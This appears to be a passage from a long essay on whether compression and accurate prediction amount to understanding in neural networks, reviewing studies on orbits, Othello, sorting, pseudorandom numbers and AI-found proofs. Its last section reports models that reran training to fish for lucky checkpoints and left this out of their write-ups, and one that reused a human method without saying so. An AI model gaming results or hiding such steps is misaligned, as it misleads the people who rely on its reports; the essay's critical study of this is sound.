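log(score) = a − b × (bits per character)

On this curve, equal savings multiply the score by the same factor. If saving 0.05 bits per character raised a model's score from 20 to 25, saving another 0.05 would raise it to about 31. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. The curve fit the data clearly better than a straight line did, though it fit single tasks less well than all the tasks together. It cannot continue once scores approach 100%.

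The curve fits the earlier point about how the bits are distributed. The last few reductions in compressed size are small but come from words that are hard to predict, so a good deal of ability may depend on them.

### Two measures that are not code lengths

Some papers use the word "compression" for a quantity computed from a model's internal states. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, studied 18 models from three families. As a model reads, it represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The usual measure asks how small a region the points occupy:

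compression = −½ × (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … )

where each λ is the variance of the points along one direction. This formula doesn't contain the probability that the model gave to any word, and nobody could reconstruct a text from the result.

The measure's correlation with the models' benchmark ranking was only 0.445 across all 18 models, but within the three families it was 0.829, 0.886 and 1.000. The logarithm partly explains the difference, because shrinking a direction's variance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the score as much as shrinking it from 1 to 0.01, even though 0.01 is already very small. Models with many directions of almost no variance therefore look highly compressed. When Zang and colleagues corrected for this, the correlation across families rose to 0.965.

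So the figure of 0.445 doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who measured something else, but it shows how misleading a correlation within one family can be. Each family had six models, and the larger ones were generally better. The uncorrected measure followed size almost perfectly (0.935 across all the models), so within a family it could predict ability just by reflecting size.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, use yet another measure to compare models with people. They took 1,049 words that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with ratings of how typical each item was. They then grouped the same words using the internal representations of more than 40 models. To score a grouping, they added two costs:

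bits that the group gives about the item + spread within the groups

Suppose there are eight animals. Putting them all in one group gives no information about which animal is meant, two groups of four give one bit, and eight groups of one give three bits. Fewer groups take fewer bits, but the animals within each group are less alike, which increases the spread.

The models' groups resembled people's categories fairly well. They matched people's sense of what is typical much less well, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. By the study's measure, the models' groups were also more efficient compressions than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

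That may be true, but the comparison favours the models. The grouping method minimises the spread between a model's own representations, so categories that people made for other purposes would be unlikely to do better. The weak results on typicality mostly come from representations of single words at the model's input, and a model might still rate robins as more typical if prompted.

The study also reports little relationship between the cost and performance on MMLU, with a correlation of −0.20. It separately gives ρ = 0.51, which would be a considerable correlation if ρ had the same meaning as elsewhere in the paper. In any case, people may have good reasons to keep more information than the lowest-cost summary contains. The study also concerns lossy compression, so it doesn't show that a shorter lossless code goes with less understanding.

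### Whether size explains both

Larger models trained on more text compress better and also score better on tests. Perhaps greater scale improves both, and compression has no special connection to ability.

Defenders of the compression view can reply that extra parameters raise a model's scores by helping it predict better. If so, two models with the same bits per character should do about equally well even if one is ten times larger. Huang and colleagues' results give this some support, since one line fits models of very different sizes and designs. But size and bits per character are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate in a few dozen models. DeepSeek's coding models were exceptions, consistently scoring above the line. The researchers suspect, but could not check, that these models had trained on material resembling the tests.

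The comparison gets harder as models improve. People have some freedom in what they write next, so no predictor can get the average code length of text below a certain limit, its entropy. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.55 bits per byte for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for the largest Llama 3.1 model on the same collection of text, although the two have very different designs. The gap is so small that a different choice of text might well reverse their order.

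Badger and Neligeorge also argue that a model can compress its training data too much. Once its log loss on those data falls below their entropy, it is memorising accidental details, and it will do worse on new text than a model whose loss stopped at the entropy. In their experiments, models trained to approach the estimated entropy of each token generalised better. This is why it matters that Huang and colleagues used text the models were unlikely to have seen.

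### Further training and tools

Nearly all the models that people talk to are trained further after learning to predict text, usually on example conversations and human ratings. This training changes what they can do, but it tends to make them worse at compressing ordinary text.

*Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) gives figures for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. They are in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. The base model had a perplexity of 12.66 and the chat version about 17.04, or

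log₂ 12.66 ≈ 3.66 bits and log₂ 17.04 ≈ 4.09 bits per token.

The chat version's code is thus about 12% longer. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports a similar loss for the same pair of models and a smaller one for the OLMo model. But its method found 26 kinds of text on which the two Llama models clearly differed, and the chat version predicted 17 of them better. Both chat models predicted conversational phrases better.

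Overconfidence is probably part of the reason the code is longer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) shows that models trained on human ratings put nearly all their probability on a single next token. That suits an assistant, which has to settle on one reply, but it adds many bits to the code whenever the guess is wrong.

None of this shows that chat models know more. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compares six base models with their chat versions and finds that the base models generally did better on specialist knowledge. But perplexity ranked the base models well and was unreliable for the chat versions. Someone defending compression as a measure of ability could test chat models on conversations instead, where they would surely compress better. They would then have to choose the right text for each kind of training before they could use code length to judge ability.

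Tools cause a related problem. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) measures the code length of whole systems, in which a model can look things up or use other programs. In all five of its small experiments, these additions shortened the code. For example, a program that rules out illegal chess moves leaves fewer moves to choose between. Code length is a sensible measure of how much a tool contributes. But the code gets shorter whether the model knows the rules of chess or merely has access to a program that applies them, so we can't tell from the number of bits which part of the system understands chess, if any does.

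The correlations therefore support the evidential claim mainly for base models, on new text that requires the ability in question. If one base model compresses such text into clearly fewer bits than another, it is probably more capable. The correlations don't support the sufficiency claim, which requires a code length that guarantees understanding, because the results don't identify one. They also can't establish the identity claim, since two quantities can rise together without being identical.

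### Skill and the speed of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet would question whether the benchmarks measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns limited knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. A model that writes a good program after training on millions of them may be very skilled without being very intelligent in this sense.

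This is a strong objection to reading Huang and colleagues' title literally. Their models had seen enormous amounts of text similar to the test material, and final log loss doesn't measure how much training a model needed. The objection matters less for understanding, because someone who took twenty years to understand chemistry still understands it.

Compression can measure the speed of learning if one uses the prequential code, which adds up the losses during training. Suppose two learners start at 2 bits per symbol and drop to 1 bit, one after 1,000 symbols and the other after 100,000. Their final log loss is the same, but over the first 100,000 symbols the fast learner needs 2,000 + 99,000 = 101,000 bits and the slow one needs 200,000.

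Chollet would still want the tasks to be new, and he uses Kolmogorov complexity to define how new a task is. He takes the shortest program that does best on the training examples and measures how much of the information in a good solution to the later task is missing from that program. If a lot is missing, a learner that kept only the shortest program for its past experience would be badly prepared, and one that kept some apparently useless details might do better.

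## What structure accurate predictors have learned: orbits, board games and internal mechanisms

A model can score well on tests without anyone knowing what it has learned about the source of its data. To find out, researchers train small models on data from a source they know exactly, such as simulated planets or a board game. They then look for a world model, an internal representation whose states and relations match those of the source.

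### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planetary motion as well as Kepler did would also learn Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict what came next.

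It predicted very well, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its R², the share of the variation in positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

To see what lay behind these predictions, the researchers devised a test they call an inductive bias probe. A learner with a world model should use that model's states to generalize from a few examples of a new task. The simplest case is a walker on a line of five places, who starts at place 1 and moves left, moves right or stays at each step. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at place 2. The researchers label each place 0 or 1 at random, train a copy of the network on 100 labelled walks, and see how it labels new ones. They repeat this with 100 different labellings. A network that tracks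 the walker's place should give walks the same label if they end in the same place, and often different labels if they don't.

Vafa and colleagues score both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. All their networks had learned to predict only legal steps for the walker, but the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same place alike and 0.68 for telling different places apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures.

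For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the rest of the orbit. The researchers created 100 tasks whose answers depended on this state in a simple way. After training on a task, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law says that

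F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training the network on thousands of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five formulas.

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
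| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the network's formulas don't include distance. When the researchers gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times. This kind of search always returns a formula, so the network's formulas are probably best read as a sign that its predictions followed no simple law.

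The network may not have been able to learn a small planet's mass from positions, because the mass hardly affects the orbit. However, the researchers supplied two true forces from every test system, which is enough in principle to determine whatever stays constant in that system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong law, with the force proportional to m₁/e^r.

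They tried a smaller version on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each system, they gave the models 450 positions and the force at ten of those positions. Most of the results were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and language models have improved a lot since.

### Boards that allow the same moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But on the inductive bias probe, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

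The trained transformer was better at telling boards apart when they allowed different next moves (a score of 0.63) than when they allowed the same ones (0.46). Networks trained to fill in the whole board often got squares wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves correct.

Log loss explains why this is good enough for prediction. If a player picks at random among ten legal moves, no predictor can average less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and one that gives each of those moves equal probability achieves this even if it represents the other squares incorrectly. Those squares may matter later, but a transformer has access to all the earlier moves before each prediction, so it can compute the squares when they are needed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the pattern to the part of the training signal that directly rewards features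 that help predict the next move.

Such networks still learn something about the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined an earlier Othello network using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read information from a network's internal states. The probes were about 99% accurate at identifying whether a square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. Vafa and colleagues' own transformer also benefited from its earlier training when it learned new tasks about the board. It identified which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch.

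The inductive bias probe is also a harsh test here because it labels boards at random, so two boards that differ by one disc may get opposite labels. A good human player would probably expect them to get the same one. Still, a network may not use all the information that a probe can read from it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the board that a probe read from a network and the move the network predicted.

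### Three changes to the orbit experiment

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the transformer's failure on orbits to the design of the experiment. They identify three assumptions that physicists take for granted but the transformer lacked.

The first is spatial smoothness, meaning that nearby points are alike. Each coordinate is divided into 7,000 bins that start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined Vafa and colleagues' trained network and found that the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces that depend on them. In their simpler experiment with points moving back and forth on a line, the map's error grew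 quickly with the number of bins. By their formula, ten times as many bins would require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

They therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this made its predictions unstable. Small errors in one prediction fed into the next, and simulated planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the versions that used bins.

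But it still didn't use Newton's forces. For that, Liu and colleagues had to add temporal locality, the assumption that the immediate past is enough to determine the future. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network given only the last two positions has to compute that pull, but one given 100 can instead fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve.

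The networks' internal states matched this expectation:

| Positions the network could see | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

This is good evidence that the original failure wasn't inevitable, but the new task was easier. Every planet orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the suns had different masses, and two positions aren't enough to determine a sun's mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, which don't show what the network would do with a new task.

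In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and changed the training. They trained a transformer of about the same size to estimate each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Kepler's law of equal areas is equivalent to angular momentum staying constant. The transformer's forecasts improved, even though it didn't use the angular momentum estimates to make them. So researchers can get more physics into a network of this kind, but in both studies people who already knew the physics chose what to add.

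### When the curve-fitter predicts better

Liu and colleagues' Kepler-like network made more accurate long-range predictions than the Newton-like one, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing between them by prediction error would therefore pick the network that represents forces less accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model.

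One can defend the curve-fitter because, as with the two lights, nothing in the data favoured the deeper account based on forces. In both studies the planets didn't pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Vafa and colleagues even generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A network that had recovered that procedure would have contained Kepler's equation, and forces would have been unnecessary. It would also be strange to say that Kepler understood nothing about planets because he didn't know about gravity.

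This defence works for Liu and colleagues' network, which represented the ellipses almost perfectly. It works less well for the original network, which also did badly when Vafa and colleagues probed it using simple functions of positions and velocities as well as masses. Its predictions were extremely accurate, but neither Kepler's picture nor Newton's seems to describe how it made them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

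*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, and running it on all the pixels draws a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers then trained a second network with the same layout of neurons to copy the picture, using the usual method of making small corrections to its weights.

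The output of each neuron can also be drawn as a picture, which shows how each network builds the skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and the later layers reuse it. Changing one weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the two sides don't match until the last layer, and changing any weight just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's organisation "fractured" because the network represents one regularity in separate pieces, and "entangled" because those pieces interfere with unrelated features.

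The two networks predict the pixels equally well, so they have the same log loss. A compressionist can reply that they might still differ in code length. A network that stores one side of a face and reuses it for the other contains less information than one that stores each side separately, so a good enough code for the weights should describe it in fewer bits. On this view, the skulls support the link between compression and understanding but count against measuring compression by prediction alone.

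Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model. As a sign of the same problem in language models, they cite GPT-3, which correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. They tried each question only three times. Newer models rarely make such simple mistakes, but the skull example shows that correct answers don't rule out a fractured organisation.

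### Two ways to sort a list

The skull networks will never receive a new pixel as input, so their different organisation doesn't affect their output until someone changes the weights. In networks that sort numbers, internal organisation can affect the answers. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to put 16 different numbers in order. Each had two attention layers, the parts that let a network draw on earlier tokens. All learned to sort perfectly, with almost no loss, but when the researchers disabled the second attention layer, some sorted as well as before and others failed completely.

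Only the random starting weights determined which method a network learned. In one set of 100 networks, the 26 that used both attention layers could also sort much longer lists, but those that used one could not.

The one-layer networks have trouble with numbers that are close together. They can't sort 16 consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in random order. If the numbers run from 1 to 128, only about one in 10^18 random lists of 16 is consecutive, and the training used about 250 million lists. Failing on such lists therefore adds almost nothing to the average loss. In longer lists the numbers are closer together, so the weakness matters much more.

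More elaborate methods do not consistently work better or worse on new input lengths. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the ones that relied on a single attention layer worked better on longer lists. Neither low loss nor the number of layers in use reliably indicated whether a network had learned a general method.

### A general method for predicting pseudorandom numbers

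Training for prediction can nevertheless produce a compact, general algorithm. One of the best-documented cases involves linear congruential generators, which computers use to produce numbers that look random. Each number comes from the one before:

next number = (a × current number + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, the sequence goes 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, and so on. (Unlike the generators that cryptographers rely on, this kind is easy to break.)

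Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences and tested them on values of a and c absent from the training data. A single-layer transformer was enough for m = 2,048. Larger ones reached 100% accuracy for m = 2^32 once given enough of a sequence. These larger models were trained on about a million combinations of a and c out of more than 10^18 suitable ones, so they couldn't have memorised the answers.

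The researchers worked out how the one-layer network predicts the numbers. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four, and the last three every eight. In the example above, 1 and 5 are four steps apart, so their binary forms, 0001 and 0101, end in the same two digits. The network looks back by the largest power of two that fits in the sequence so far, copies the digits that must be the same, and uses other earlier numbers to compute the rest.

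Several findings support this account. Accuracy rises in steps as the sequence reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 numbers and so on. The network's internal states group numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 4 and higher powers of two, although each number started as an arbitrary symbol. When the researchers blocked everything except the network's strongest link to an earlier number, the network could still copy the low digits but not predict the high ones.

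Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, extended the result to generators that scramble their output further. Transformers could predict some of these even when given only one bit of each number.

I would say the network has found real structure in the source and has a method that works far beyond its training examples. But its method differs from the generator's and isn't the most economical one. Someone who knew the formula and m could work out a and c from three consecutive numbers. In the example, the first two differences are 7 and 3, and 5 is the only multiplier that turns 7 into 3 (mod 16). Every later number would then take no bits to encode, while the network needs a much longer sequence before it can predict reliably.

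### How far these networks were from the shortest code

A compressionist can accept all these failures and still defend the sufficiency claim, because none of the networks came close to the shortest possible description. At 16 bits per parameter, the orbit network takes up about 1.7 billion bits. A program that solves Kepler's equation would take perhaps ten thousand. (Prequential coding might give the network a much smaller figure.)

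Some evidence suggests that shorter programs and general methods go together. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small trained transformers into a programming language and removed every line that made little difference to the output. On eight of their 11 algorithmic tasks, they had networks that also worked on longer inputs than those in training. They could reduce all of these networks to short programs, but not the networks that failed on longer inputs. The largest reduction was for a network that finds the most common letter in a string, whose program went from 16,201,616 lines to three.

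The number of lines isn't a code length, since one line can refer to a large table of numbers. The shortened programs also had to agree with the networks on only 90% of inputs. The pattern was less clear for formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules, where the method succeeded for nine of the 14 networks that could handle longer inputs. Still, this is the kind of result compressionists should hope for, because it connects generality with the size of the model, not only with its loss.

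A network can also be very small from the start. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes one with 280 adjustable parameters that trained on logical formulas nested one or two levels deep and could then evaluate formulas of any depth. But its designers had built much of the method into its structure, so a fair measure of its size would have to include that structure as well as the parameters.

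The orbit network's predictions were already nearly perfect, so most of the possible saving in code length lay in L(M), the length of the model itself. A defender who responds by demanding a shorter model therefore has to give up the view that predicting the next token well is enough. That version of the sufficiency claim fails for orbits and for sorting, at least when the data are as narrow as they were in these experiments.

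Broader data would give the claim a fairer test. If the planets pulled on one another and the records also covered moons, tides and thrown stones, ellipses would no longer fit everything, and a law of force would save bits in every part of the data. Language models learn from text that is at least that varied, but nobody can write down the source of that text in a few equations and check whether a model has found it.

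## When to say that a strong predictor comprehends

Since nobody can write down the source of ordinary text, people have to judge language models on other evidence. They can look at how well a model handles new cases, at the mechanisms inside it, or at whether people can rely on it and learn from it. In humans these usually go together, but in the leading models of late 2026 they often don't.

### What the later training changes

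Developers first train these models to predict text, then train them by trial and error on proofs, programs and other work that software can check, and connect them to tools. Sutskever's argument covers only the first stage. Log loss rewards a model for giving a high probability to what a person wrote next, whereas a proof checker accepts any valid proof, even one that a person would have been unlikely to write. A new proof from one of these models is poor evidence that compressing text is enough for understanding, because the later training may have supplied whatever was missing.

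Description length also doesn't capture some of what these models achieve. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than eight years. A short program that tried every possible proof in order would eventually print a valid one, so some proof of the theorem has a Kolmogorov complexity barely above that of the theorem's statement. By Chaitin's measure, which ignores running time, the axioms had already compressed the result. But that program would not finish before the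 end of the universe, and the models added a way to find a proof in a feasible amount of time.

Some of the earlier objections are weaker here. No lookup table could have contained the proof, because nobody had written it. Grounding matters less than it does for a word like "coconut", since mathematical terms arguably get most of their meaning from their relations to one another. The explanation objection still applies, because a proof can establish a theorem without helping anyone see why it is true. Wilkenfeld's account is about persons, so it does not settle whether the models understand.

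### Five signs of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann list five signs that someone understands a domain. The person can explain its principles concisely, predict new data, solve hard problems they haven't seen before, and say what would happen if things were different. Their mistakes also follow a pattern that reflects the limits of their assumptions. Queloz and Beckmann think the signs work because humans, at least, find it difficult to show them consistently without the underlying mental model. Language models are trained on millions of explanations by people who did have such mental models, so each sign needs to be reassessed before it is applied to a language model.

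Explanation is the easiest sign of understanding to produce without understanding, because a model can repeat a good explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) introduces benchmarks to detect this. They start from keystone questions, which people can normally answer correctly only if they understand the concept. A model with potemkin understanding answers these questions correctly but can't use the concept. For example, it might define an ABAB rhyme scheme perfectly but fail to complete a four-line verse in one. Mancoridis and colleagues found such failures to be pervasive and question the validity of benchmarks that developers widely trust. Exams for people can be short because human misunderstandings are fairly predictable, so a few questions catch most of them. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions may miss the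 problem.

This is a good argument against trusting definitions, but it is less convincing as an argument that the models lacked comprehension altogether. People also misapply concepts they can define, and we usually say they partly understand them. A model might fail to finish the verse because it handles the sounds of words badly, which would be a different weakness. The study dates from June 2025, so its results may not hold for the models of late 2026, but its point about exams doesn't depend on how often any particular model fails.

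Prediction can be just as misleading, as the orbit network showed. Unfamiliar counterfactual questions are better. Familiar ones are not, because a model's training data may already describe what would happen to an apple without gravity. Many problems that are hard for people are not hard for a model, so hard cases have to be chosen by their difficulty for the model.

Patterned errors are the hardest sign to interpret. The sorting networks with one attention layer failed in a very regular way, on numbers that were close together. The pattern was evidence that they followed a rule, but the wrong one for sorting.

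A better test would look for several signs of comprehension together, using material that nobody has written about. An examiner could invent a machine, ask the model to explain how it works, and then ask what would happen if someone removed a part. A model that had only learned to produce good explanations would probably give an answer that didn't fit its explanation.

### Looking for the mechanism

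Another policy is to find out how a model gets its answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the inner workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to claim that they only imitate patterns. Some mechanisms unify many cases, much as understanding does. But a single model also runs quite different mechanisms in parallel, which makes it unlike a human mind.

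Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out what researchers should look for. On his account, a system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of the thing.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links connect the model to the thing.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

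Compression is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient, because a network can also compress its training data by using a shortcut, such as recognising an object from its background.

One example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap round, as they do on a clock. At first it got only the sums in its training data right, but much later in training it began to get others right too. Researchers who examined its workings found that it was adding by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60, which is 2 o'clock. This improvement depended on a training penalty for large parameters, which favours simpler solutions. Without the penalty, the network went on memorising. Compressionists can fairly cite this case as support, though the pressure to be simple came from the penalty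 and not from prediction error alone.

Freeborn also describes an experiment in which researchers altered an Othello network's internal record of the board but left the list of moves it was given unchanged. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the network used that record to make its predictions.

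Freeborn thinks that most networks nevertheless have a "fractured" understanding, made of many pieces that each work locally. He borrows the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's distinction between unified theories, in which evidence for one part also supports the others, and "monstrous" theories, which just join unrelated claims together. While the clock network was memorising, a correct answer to one sum was not evidence that it would get others right, but it was once the network had learned to rotate.

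Evidence about mechanisms would be the best kind if researchers could get it for the systems that people most want to judge. So far, the clearest cases are small networks that do simple tasks. Freeborn leaves language models to be treated separately, because people often confuse whether a model understands the language with whether this gives it an understanding of the world.

His account does help with tools. He counts the steps around a network as part of the system if they are fixed in advance and run automatically in normal use. So the system that understands may include a proof checker that the model runs as part of its ordinary work, but not one that a mathematician runs afterwards.

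### Two results that people had to work out afterwards

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is intractable. The proof comes with a Lean certificate. But according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs by the next day.

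His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She could not read the paper without help from an AI. The paper mentioned earlier work without discussing how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. It also introduced a completely new code, which she called "alien craziness". When she asked the model Astra for a reasonable statement of what one component of the proof achieves, it assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper.

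If performance on new cases decides the matter, this is about as strong as evidence gets. Blindly trying steps until the checker accepts a proof is as infeasible as using a lookup table. With ten options at each of 1,000 steps, there are 10^1000 possible proofs, so something in the system must have been very good at telling which steps were worth trying. The paper failed as teaching, although Astra's answer to Moshkovitz suggests that a model can be much better at answering questions about a proof than at writing it up.

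The Jacobian conjecture makes a clearer case, because the result is small enough to check by hand. It concerns maps that turn several complex numbers into the same number of others using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, points that are close enough together always have different outputs. According to the conjecture, points far apart must then have different outputs too. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place:

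(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0).

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample by computer the same day. This established that the map worked, but it wasn't obvious why. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, while a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find such a map.

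Tao posted an explanation a day after the announcement. The product of a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q is a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been L, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This is why three points can have the same output. If L and Q have no root in common, one can still tell from the cubic which root belongs to L after both change slightly, so nearby pairs never give the same cubic (once their scale is fixed). The remaining step is to show that a certain three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can prove this by calculation, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

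People can understand the map to different degrees. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen's *Jacobian Conjecture* explains why certain terms appear in it, but not why they have the coefficients they do. Tao's explanation goes much further, and mathematicians who read it understand the map better than those who have only checked that it is a counterexample.

This is a problem for the identity claim, because Tao's explanation increased understanding of the counterexample but made the description longer. The map takes three lines to write down, and the explanation takes pages. The explanation replaces 1,329 apparent coincidences with a single idea, but that saves no bits here, because the coincidences already follow from the three lines by routine algebra. It may save bits in a wider area of mathematics, as in the case of π.

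The map alone can't show whether Fable used anything like Tao's idea to find it, because that is a question about mechanism. Talking to a model afterwards may not help either. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. A human discoverer who said this would seem not to have understood their own work, but the model just hadn't learned of the discovery. This is one of many cases where a sensible inference about people fails for models.

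### An experiment with noisy feedback

Most research gives much less reliable feedback than a proof checker does. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for further training language models that have already learned to predict text. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

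Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous assessment. After an adjustment for how much it slowed training, the figure was 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, so a run could score better by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own.

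Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. But they report that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, which is correct reasoning about chance. So the episode is strong evidence against trusting the models' reports, but weaker evidence that they don't understand statistics. Queloz and Beckmann treat understanding as a guide to whom we can trust, but it is a guide to competence, and competent researchers can still mislead people.

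The models' lack of good ideas explains only part of the failure. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method during training, still didn't match it. Astra came closest by partly reimplementing the method without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up.

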